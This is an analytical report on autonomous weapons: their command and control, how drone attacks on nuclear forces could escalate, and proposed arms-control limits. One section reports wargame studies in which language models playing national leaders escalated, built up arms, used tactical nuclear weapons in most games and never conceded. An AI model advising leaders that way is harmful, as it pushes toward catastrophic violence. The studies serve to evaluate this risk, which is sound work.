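Knowing which country owned the drones may not show whether its government ordered the attack. If a rogue officer or an intruder launched them, the government could truthfully deny having ordered it, but its denial would be no easier to believe than after a malfunction.

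### Can machines tighten command?

Leaders can also control machines in ways they have never been able to control soldiers. An army cannot stop a soldier from firing a loaded rifle at the wrong person, but it can build a drone that needs a valid code to arm and will not leave a set area or fly after a set time. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires protection against tampering, technology that staff can audit, and clear procedures for switching functions off. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also calls for military AI that is controllable and protected from unauthorised interference, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

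These measures would be most useful against panic, disobedience and theft. An angry operator could not send a drone past a fixed boundary, and a militia that stole a drone could do little with it without the code. Secure logs could also make people more willing to refuse orders. If soldiers in Seoul moved slowly because they feared prosecution, a permanent record of who gave and approved each order would give others more reason to hesitate. A log might also help a government prove that an officer had acted without permission, though a suspicious rival could dismiss it as a forgery.

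Codes and boundaries protect much less against the people who are entitled to change them. Forethought therefore wants several senior officials to share control, so that no individual can direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The United States will soon have to decide how far to share control in this way, because it is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. This would be its twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct American forces (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

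War would create pressure to loosen any such arrangement. The 2023 directive already allows the deputy defence secretary to waive its special review of autonomous weapons in cases of "urgent military need". If three officials must all give approval, an enemy can paralyse the force by killing one of them or cutting off their communications. An army that fears this will name deputies, hand out more codes or let the weapons proceed when headquarters does not answer, and each of these steps gives someone else a way to start an attack.

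## How could an autonomous conventional attack lead to nuclear war?

An attack by autonomous weapons is most likely to kill a million people if it leads to nuclear war. Maas and colleagues see a much higher potential for global catastrophe where military AI and nuclear weapons meet than in drone swarms alone. A drone attack with ordinary explosives could frighten a government into using a nuclear weapon, even if no machine was in charge of one.

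### Attacks on nuclear forces and their warning systems

The political scientist Barry Posen described the basic danger in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. In a conventional war, one side may destroy some of the other's nuclear forces, on purpose or as a side effect. For example, NATO ships hunting Soviet attack submarines might also have sunk submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The Soviet government might then have concluded that NATO was trying to disarm it, and that it had to use its remaining nuclear weapons or lose them.

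James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment extended the argument to warning and command systems in his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*. Many radars, satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A country that loses such a radar cannot easily tell whether the attack was meant to help the attacker's bombers get through or to hide incoming nuclear missiles.

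Autonomous weapons could cause this confusion more often. A radar-hunting drone identifies its target by its signal, which doesn't show what else the radar does. Commanders can forbid attacks on known warning radars, but not on radars whose second purpose they haven't discovered. Pilots often know no more than their commanders, so the bigger difference between autonomous and piloted attacks is scale. A mass launch could hit dozens of radars before anyone noticed the enemy's alarm, and losing dozens looks much more like preparation for a nuclear strike than losing one.

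Russia's official policy allows it to answer such attacks with nuclear weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which Russia has said since 2024 that it could do so. One is an attack on critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response, which the 2020 version of the policy also covered. Another is reliable data on a "massive launch" of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. For other conventional aggression, the 2020 version required a danger to the very existence of the state, whereas the 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The paper says it is unclear whether the Russian military has actually changed its plans.

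### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Ukraine tested this policy on 1 June 2025 with Operation Spiderweb. Its security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones at air bases deep inside Russia, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones flew out of wooden cabins on lorries parked near the bases, and the Russian drivers did not know what they were carrying. Each drone cost between $600 and $1,000, Bondar writes in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The SBU also meant to attack a fifth base, Ukrainka, but the munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

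People flew most or all of these drones. President Zelensky said that evening that the operation involved "a corresponding number of drone operators" (President of Ukraine, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory*, 2025). SBU head Vasyl Maliuk later said he assigned each operator a particular aircraft (UNN, *Head of the SSU revealed some details of the "Spiderweb" special operation*). The operators were in Ukraine and steered the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, and autopilot software kept the drones stable when the signal lagged.

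Accounts differ on how much the software did after that. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", according to Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* describes drones that found and struck targets independently. Bondar found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes, and the CEPA analyst Federico Borsari found no direct evidence that the drones used machine vision to aim. Because people chose the target aircraft in advance, Spiderweb was probably not an autonomous attack in the Pentagon's sense. It is good evidence of how a nuclear power responds when cheap drones destroy part of its nuclear forces, but we can learn little from it about what autonomy would change.

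Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including 34 per cent of the strategic bombers that carry cruise missiles. The confirmed damage is smaller. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counts seven Tu-95 heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium bombers and a transport plane destroyed. Kristensen and colleagues find the same bomber losses in satellite images, and American officials estimated that around ten aircraft were destroyed. With 117 drones for 11 bombers, Ukraine used between ten and eleven drones per bomber destroyed, which would cost about $10,000 at the upper price.

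Russia had about 52 Tu-95s, so it lost roughly one in seven. The loss mattered less to its nuclear forces than to its conventional bombing of Ukraine. Kristensen and his co-authors count nearly 1,800 deployed Russian strategic warheads, of which only about 200 are at bomber bases. The other 1,600 or so are on missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines, none of which Spiderweb hit.

### How Russia responded

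CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. Russian officials said little at first, though President Putin told President Trump that he would respond. On the night of 5–6 June, Russia attacked Kyiv and other cities with 452 drones and missiles, and its defence ministry called the attack a response to "terrorist acts" (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia claims nighttime strikes on Ukraine were retaliation for Operation Spider's Web*, 2025). CGTN (2025) reported that 80 people were injured.

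This was probably not much of a retaliation. Russia had launched 472 drones the night before Spiderweb, and only 407 on 5–6 June, along with 45 missiles. Zelensky had said on 1 June that Ukrainian intelligence already expected another massive strike. Russia may have given a new reason for an attack it was going to make anyway.

Analysts disagree about whether Spiderweb met Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons. CSIS thinks it did, because it damaged part of Russia's nuclear force. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in that force, told Meduza (2025) that the attack could not justify a nuclear reply under the doctrine. Podvig's reading fits the text better, since the condition requires an attack that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and losing seven bombers would not. It is also unclear what would meet the condition about massive launches across Russia's border. Spiderweb's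 drones took off inside Russia rather than flying across the border. Ordinary Ukrainian attacks of more than a thousand drones do cross it, but Russia has not answered those with nuclear weapons either. The conditions seem to describe what Russia might do, without committing it to do anything.

Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, attributes the restraint to the bombers' conventional role. Russia had used them for years to fire conventional missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine, so they had in practice become conventional weapons and a legitimate target. He concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional war.

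Russia's reaction also seems to have depended on who was behind an attack. According to CSIS, Russia reacted quietly when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in 2023. It reacted more strongly when it thought the West was involved. After Ukraine struck two Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, a Russian deputy foreign minister warned the United States that it was underestimating how Russia might respond. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia that November, Russia struck Ukraine with a new missile that can also carry nuclear warheads.

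Sceptics see Spiderweb as evidence against Posen's whole argument. An analyst writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that many of his colleagues overestimate the pressure to use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on nuclear forces, and calls their logic "empirically unsupported". *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* argues instead that Russia's nuclear warnings failed to stop Ukraine from attacking. Both points are fair. If a government ignores such an attack once, its warnings may also deter less the next time, and it may feel that it has to do more to restore their effect.

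But Spiderweb carried less risk of escalation than some attacks would. Posen's argument centres on the fear that a nuclear strike will follow, and Russia had no reason to expect one because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. If American drones had destroyed the same eleven bombers during a crisis, Russian commanders would have had to consider whether nuclear missiles would follow. Russia also knew within hours who had attacked, because Ukraine announced it.

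The risk of escalation also depends on the target. Open Nuclear Network, a research group on nuclear risk, warns that the muted response may lead Ukraine to believe it could attack missile or submarine bases just as safely, although Russia depends on its missiles and submarines far more than on its bombers. Starchak notes that the locations of docked submarines and missile systems are also known, and that similar attacks on them may follow.

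Autonomy would have made a larger attack possible. The SBU needed 117 skilled operators working at the same time, over phone networks that Russia could have switched off if warned. With software that reliably recognised bombers, the SBU would have needed neither the operators nor the networks, and the size of the attack would have depended on how many drones it could smuggle in. Russia would have found it much harder to show restraint after an attack ten times as large on every part of its nuclear forces at once.

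Russia responded to its losses by moving its bombers. According to Kristensen and colleagues, most Tu-95s are now at Ukrainka, in the far east, and the newer Tu-160s are scattered among several bases. Moving them was safer than the two alternatives Starchak describes, which are keeping bombers constantly in the air or ready to take off at the first warning. Either would leave a country less time to discover that a warning was false. Starchak says Russia lacks the satellites and radars to make takeoff on warning work.

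### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Bombers on an open runway are the easiest nuclear weapons to find. Russia and several other countries rely on hard-to-find missiles on submarines or lorries for their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Horowitz describes how drones and software could make these missiles easier to find. Drones could watch roads continuously, and algorithms could combine their pictures with satellite and radar data quickly enough to follow a launcher almost in real time. At sea, an opponent could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect submarines on their way to the open ocean.

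He doubts that this would work, partly because a launcher can move before the weapon arrives. A drone launched from 500 kilometres away at 180 km/h would take about two hours and 47 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could travel up to 111 kilometres in any direction, which gives a search area nearly as large as Switzerland, though roads would narrow it. A drone already circling five kilometres away would arrive in 100 seconds, during which the launcher could travel only about a kilometre. A disarming attack would therefore need armed drones close to nearly every launcher beforehand, deep inside a country that was looking for them.

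Submarines are harder still, because underwater drones are too small to carry much power, have to be quiet, and can barely use radio. Horowitz expects that even watching the passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve, as well as AI.

An attacker also has to destroy almost every launcher. If it destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it destroys all n is pⁿ.

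| Mobile launchers | 90% chance of destroying each | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 0.6% | 37% |

If each strike succeeded or failed independently, an attack on 100 launchers with even a 99 per cent success rate would probably leave at least one able to fire. Few governments would start a war on those terms. But the outcomes would be linked. A single flaw in the tracking software could save many launchers, and a hacked communications network could expose them all.

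Tracking that is too unreliable for an attacker to trust could still frighten the country that owns the launchers into putting them on higher alert or firing them early. If it has ten launchers and suspects that its rival now has a 90% chance of finding each one, it faces about a one-in-three chance of losing them all. Countries with small arsenals have the most reason to worry, and probably the fewest means of finding out how good their rival's tracking is.

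### When a conventional war goes too fast

Autonomous weapons could also create pressure for nuclear use without attacking any nuclear weapons. Horowitz describes a government that fears it could lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons, or that an attack might kill its leaders first. Such a government might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before anything lands. It might also pre-delegate launch authority to commanders who are likely to survive.

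Russia's rules for authorising nuclear use show why killing leaders matters. Kristensen and his co-authors report that analysts believe only the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and that one of the other two must sign the president's order. The second signature protects against a reckless president, but if small drones could kill all three people in one morning, requiring it could also prevent any retaliation. That would give Russia a reason to grant others the authority in advance.

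The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to address this problem. In most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the general staff and wait for a reply. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Horowitz notes that people still disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. This matters because a machine that launches by itself is much more dangerous than one that passes the decision to officers in a bunker. Either version might have made a crisis safer in one respect, since a leader who knows that retaliation is certain doesn't have to rush to launch.

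Launch on warning depends on the warning being right. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the system. Others think this is exaggerated, because Petrov could not order a launch and his superiors would have checked ground radars, which showed nothing. But his superiors would have had only minutes to check, at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American attack.

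The risk depends heavily on how many people check an alarm. Suppose a country gets one serious false alarm every ten years. If its officers mistake one in a hundred of these for a real attack, it would launch by mistake about once every thousand years. If an unsupervised automated system mistook one in ten, that would happen about once a century. These rates are invented, and good software might do better than tired officers. But engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are no recordings of real nuclear ones.

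Horowitz gives two replies to the argument from speed. First, detecting a launch sooner could give leaders a few more minutes to decide. Second, governments with nuclear weapons already plan for conventional defeat, so losing quickly would be terrible but not unexpected. He concedes that the second reply is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, which is Acton's point. In that case, a country that is losing quickly may also be losing the equipment it needs to tell that it isn't under nuclear attack.

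### Which countries would take the risk?

Horowitz tries to reconcile the two sides of this debate by arguing that the appeal of automation depends on how secure a country feels. Automating warning or launch systems risks a fatal error, and a government that is confident it could retaliate after any attack would gain little in return. But a government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more to gain from speed and may accept that risk. He therefore expects the United States to be cautious, and thinks North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting.

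The risk also changes as a technology matures. Horowitz describes an early period in which people trust a new system more than it deserves, which encourages automation bias. After some accidents, they may trust it less than it deserves, as Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted repeating rifles that already worked. With experience, they eventually trust it about as much as its performance warrants. The first period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Too little trust can also be dangerous, for instance if officers ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz adds that a little excess distrust may be useful when officers are judging whether missiles are coming.

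The type of government could also matter. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and automating launches would remove the people who might refuse an order. But autocrats also dislike giving up control, which is a reason not to automate. Horowitz thinks that on balance they may accept more risk.

Russia does not fit this theory easily. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could cross an ocean, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. Kristensen and colleagues offer another explanation that fits his argument better, which is that Russian leaders have long believed American missile defences could one day stop their retaliation. Evidently the theory depends on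 how secure a government thinks it is, which outsiders can only guess from its behaviour. That makes the theory hard to test, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim.

If he is right, conventional drones could push a rival to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Each improvement in tracking launchers or reaching air bases would make the rival less confident in those forces. The countries most likely to respond by replacing people in their warning systems with automation would also have the least money to test it.

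### Could someone else start the war?

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war. It never happened, but an article for the Modern War Institute argues that new technology has made it more plausible, because a third party no longer needs its own nuclear weapon to start one.

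The article's examples mostly involve false information. In 2016, a fake news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a veiled nuclear threat before Israel said the story was false. In one invented scenario, somebody floods social media with fake satellite pictures of a country's missile launchers on the move, and its rival attacks first. In another, a hacker deceives two countries at once, so that each blames the other.

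A drone attack would be harder to dismiss than a faked video because it would leave wreckage and perhaps kill people. A small attack that nobody claims is also hard to trace. If a few dozen drones attacked Pakistani missile launchers during a crisis with India, Pakistan could blame India, perhaps wrongly.

Whoever tried this would face serious obstacles. The SBU spent more than 18 months on Spiderweb, with the resources of a state at war. A small attack would not threaten a country's ability to retaliate, so its leaders would have time to investigate, and the accused government would have good reason to help them. The greatest danger would come from a third party that struck when the two countries were already close to war, since it would then only need to convince one of them that the other had attacked first.

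### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some researchers have had AI systems play the leaders in such a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors, 2024) describes the best-known early test. In each run, copies of one language model led eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

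All five models escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly and for no clear reason, and they tended to build up their arms even in the calm situation. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

In 2025 Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated this game with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make, and found much less escalation. They concluded in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that it was too early to call for keeping such models out of national security work. If small changes in setup can alter the results this much, the original figures are weak evidence of how models behave in general. But an official who sets up a model carelessly could still get dangerous advice.

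Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on cities were rare, but no model chose to give in or withdraw. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

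Human leaders have faced many nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, so the models behaved very differently. But the models had only the information the game provided, and no lives were at stake. The rules may also have encouraged fighting. In League and Dawson's smaller test, the models avoided war until one side was ordered to settle the dispute on its own terms, which suggests that the goal matters a great deal.

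These experiments test language models as advisers that choose between options such as negotiation and nuclear war. A drone's software has a different task, such as deciding whether the shape in its camera is a tank. The results would matter if a president's staff asked a language model for options after a drone attack on a missile base, especially if they faced a deadline and tended to accept its answer. They provide very little evidence about whether the drones would have attacked the base in the first place.

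### Do the soldiers saved outweigh the added risk?

If machines fought in place of soldiers, fewer soldiers would die, but Aguirre argues that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would cost far more lives than this saved. Suppose a war between human armies would kill N soldiers and has a probability Pn of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. Suppose also that replacing all the soldiers with machines would save all N but change the probability to Py. The expected deaths are then

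with soldiers: N + PnM

with machines: PyM

Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in expected deaths:

(Py − Pn)M − N

Aguirre wrote (Py − Pn)(M − N) instead, which does not follow from his premises. In his version, any increase in the probability of nuclear war would outweigh the soldiers saved. In the correct version, the increase has to be larger than N/M. If the war would kill 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, N/M is 1 in 20,000. His conclusion still holds, because 1 in 20,000 is a very small increase.

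The threshold depends heavily on the size of the nuclear war. Aguirre assumes one to seven billion deaths, but a nuclear war might end after a few explosions.

| Deaths in the nuclear war | Increase in probability that cancels 50,000 soldiers saved |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 20 |
| 10 million | 1 in 200 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

For a limited nuclear war, the increase would have to be large. The argument also applies only to wars that could turn nuclear. If two countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies fought with machines, Pn and Py would both be close to zero, and the comparison would depend on the number of soldiers' lives saved.

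People disagree about whether autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely, and the formula does not settle this. If the weapons instead reduced the probability by 1 in 20,000, then by the same formula they would save another 50,000 expected lives, on top of the soldiers. One critic of Aguirre argued that incidents are less likely to escalate when fewer people die at the start, and Lin-Greenberg's war games support this for single lost drones. But autonomous weapons could also raise the probability by blinding radars, exposing launchers and shortening decision times. These effects matter most in wars between nuclear powers, where M is largest.

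The comparison also changes if autonomous weapons save lives in many wars. The same critic noted that about 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states. If autonomous weapons reduced this by a quarter, they would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years. But if a nuclear war would kill a billion people, raising the chance of one over those 30 years by 0.065 percentage points would cancel the gain. The estimates Aguirre cites for the chance of nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades range from 0.5 to 20 per cent, so nobody could measure a change that small.

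## Which limits would reduce the danger, and what have states agreed?

Governments can limit autonomous weapons without first settling whether the weapons make nuclear war more likely. But a rule that protects civilians may do nothing to stop a clash between two drone forces from growing, and vice versa. The table lists the main proposals and the dangers each one addresses.

| Limit | Danger it addresses | Military cost | Could an opponent check it? |
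|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on weapons per order | Mass killing; one flaw in many copies | Attacks arrive in smaller waves | It might count launchers, but not orders |
| Bounds on area and search time | Stray weapons; attacks that outlast a decision to stop | Some weapons expire before finding a target | Only from wreckage or long observation |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Massacre and repression | Attacks on infantry still need pilots | Partly, from captured drones |
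| Two people must authorise a launch | Rogue officers and stolen codes | Delay, and a risk that nobody can give the order | No |
| Drones disable themselves if they lose their link | Attacks that nobody can recall | Jamming defeats the weapon | Yes, by jamming it |
| Patrols hold fire unless attacked | Flash war | The enemy gets the first shot | Partly, from how patrols behave |
| Hotline or incidents agreement | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Very little | Both sides take part |

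### Limits on what the weapons can do

Capping the number of weapons that one order can release is the most direct answer to Russell's argument about scale. If each death took four drones, killing 100,000 people would take 400,000 drones. With a cap of 100 drones per order, an attacker would have to give 4,000 separate orders.

A cap also limits the effect of a shared software flaw. Suppose an army sends 96 drones in eight groups of 12 and checks where each group has struck before it releases the next. A flaw that misdirects every drone would then probably affect 12 of them instead of 96. But the defenders would face only 12 drones at a time, and if each check took five minutes, the last group would leave 35 minutes after the first. Each order also has to be a separate decision. If an officer can press the same button 4,000 times, the cap does little to limit an attack, so the rule would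 need to require a pause or a second officer.

Limits on area and time are less burdensome, and the Pentagon already requires them. A drone flying at 180 km/h can't hit anything more than 60 kilometres away if its flight is limited to 20 minutes. Long-range drones need hours to reach their targets, so it makes more sense to limit how long they search. A planner who knows what is in a valley at noon can judge fairly well what a drone will find there ten minutes later, but not what it will find at three o'clock. A timer also keeps working when the enemy interferes with satellite navigation, whereas a drone that has the wrong position may cross a boundary without detecting it.

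The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". This category includes things with a military purpose, such as tanks, but not a farmhouse that soldiers are using. The rule would prohibit the drones in *Slaughterbots*, though an autonomous weapon could still kill a tank's crew by attacking the tank. It would burden an army fighting a war like the one in Ukraine, where both sides attack infantry and civilian vehicles with drones, because those attacks would still need pilots.

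This rule would do little to prevent escalation. Bombers, missile launchers and early-warning radars are all military objectives by nature, so it would permit the attacks most likely to frighten a nuclear power. Protecting those targets would require a separate rule, under which a country might have to tell its rivals which of its radars serve its nuclear forces.

### Limits on who gives the order, and when

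Requiring two people to authorise a launch may trade readiness for safety, but the effect depends on the details. Suppose each officer has a one-in-1,000 chance of trying to misuse the force and a 90 per cent chance of being reachable during a war.

| Who can give the order | Chance of misuse | Chance that the force is usable |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| Two officers, who must both agree | 1 in 1 million | 81% |
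| Any two of three officers | About 3 in 1 million | 97% |

With the last rule, the force is safer and more usable than with a single commander. The figures assume that the officers act independently, but one missile could kill all three if they work in the same headquarters, and a president who appoints all three might choose people who will always agree. An opponent could not confirm that such a rule existed, but a government has its own reasons to adopt one because a rogue officer threatens it too.

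Armies that face heavy jamming are unlikely to make all their drones disable themselves whenever the communication link fails. They might accept this for peacetime patrols, when an unwanted attack would do the most diplomatic damage and losing a few drones would matter least. Rules against firing first are also easiest to accept on these patrols. If a rival sees a patrol hold fire for months, it has some evidence that the rule exists, but no evidence that the army would follow it in a crisis.

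Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years, and some had collided. The two sides agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance, to stop aiming weapons at each other in mock attacks, and to meet every year to discuss incidents. They did not limit the number or type of ships.

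Horowitz proposes a forum for sharing information about where and how armed forces deploy systems that use machine learning. He suggests building on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. The forum would cost very little, and neither side would have to reveal its software. However, drones can only follow their programs and cannot talk by radio as two captains can. To prevent clashes as well as discuss them afterwards, the two countries would probably have to agree on signals that both sides' software recognises, such as one that means a drone is turning away.

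A hotline would be most useful after an apparent accident, but only if the message contains something that a deliberate attacker would not want to provide. In the earlier example, a deliberate attack is ten times as likely as a malfunction, so its probability is 91 per cent before any message arrives. If a government reports every malfunction but also falsely claims one after half of its deliberate attacks, its message lowers that probability only to 83 per cent.

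Now suppose the government also hands over the routes of the drones still in the air, so that the other side can shoot them down. If only one deliberate attacker in 20 would do that, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls to 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the drop is large enough to suggest that governments should decide in advance what they would hand over, because few would give military data to a rival during a crisis without having planned it.

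### Why verification is hard

Nuclear treaties have relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI systems.

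The difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may be a single software setting. Inspectors who read the code would not know about any update the army installed afterwards. Few armies would let a rival's inspectors read the code anyway, because the inspectors might learn how to defeat the drone. Checking the drones could also fail to show how targets are chosen if the software that chooses them runs on a command computer, as CSIS expects it increasingly will.

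Restricting the supply of computer chips is not a good substitute, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, because these weapons can run on small processors and do not need large AI models. They note that Russia has fielded many such weapons despite heavy sanctions.

Inspectors could still check whether a drone has a radio. Without one, as in later versions of the V2U, a drone cannot be under human supervision in flight, though having a radio doesn't prove that anybody is using it. Inspectors might also count purpose-built launch vehicles in satellite images, so the size of a force may be easier to check than its autonomy. But Ukraine hid 117 drones in cabins on ordinary lorries, and Russia did not find them before the attack.

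In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check individual attacks afterwards. An army would keep a sealed record of the data and human decisions behind each attack, and register a short code calculated from that record. Because any later change to the record would produce a different code, the army could open the record to investigators and prove that nobody had altered it since the code was registered. The army could still fake the record at the start, and the check would come too late to calm a crisis. It would be more useful for establishing who was responsible for a massacre.

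Governments could therefore begin with limits they would want even if their rivals cheated. An army that caps how many weapons it launches at once loses some striking power, but it also protects itself against failures in its own software. The argument is weaker for a rule to hold fire, because a country benefits from that rule mainly when its rival follows it too.

### American rules, and who enforces them

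The United States relies mainly on a 2023 Department of Defense directive. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three to approve them again before troops receive them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The directive does not limit how many weapons one order can release or require a person to approve each target. It does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

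Outsiders cannot judge how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Four years later, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The update to the directive that President Trump ordered in June was due by 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The order requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If this requirement is taken literally, a drone without a radio link would not meet it after takeoff.

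A recent audit suggests that military AI projects do not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said that their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their answers may improve. By February, the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts it had authorised for the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines.

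Congress could turn parts of the policy into law. A Senate committee has drafted rules that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It does more than any other American proposal to address malfunction and loss of command.

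But the same draft urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as possible, and the House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. The Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate draft relies on that office to check the weapons. The Pentagon does not intend to wait for Congress before organising its new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent quotes a memo stating that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not arrive.

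Private companies have also tried to set limits. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to allow any lawful use, but Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using it in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary then moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence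 its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Trump's June memorandum goes further by requiring the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during a battle, but it also removes a possible check on misuse. That check was probably never very strong for small attack drones, because their software can recognise a tank without a large commercial model like Claude.

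### Britain's debate and two political promises

In June 2026, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One of them told the Financial Times that Britain's opponents would not restrain themselves in this way, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. A government may therefore abandon a limit it has set for itself once it expects to fight an opponent without one.

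The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023 to get many countries to limit themselves together. Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed it. In an official submission to the UN, the United States said the declaration's ten measures cover the full range of military uses of AI. They include legal reviews, training, testing and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The measures are not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China had endorsed the declaration when it took effect in November 2023.

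In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as a sign that both countries want to avoid an accidental war. The agreement is a political statement with no means of verification, and it covers only the decision itself. Software could still produce a false warning that leads a president to launch, and conventional drones could still attack nuclear missiles. But the promise was useful because neither leader had to give up a capability he was likely to want.

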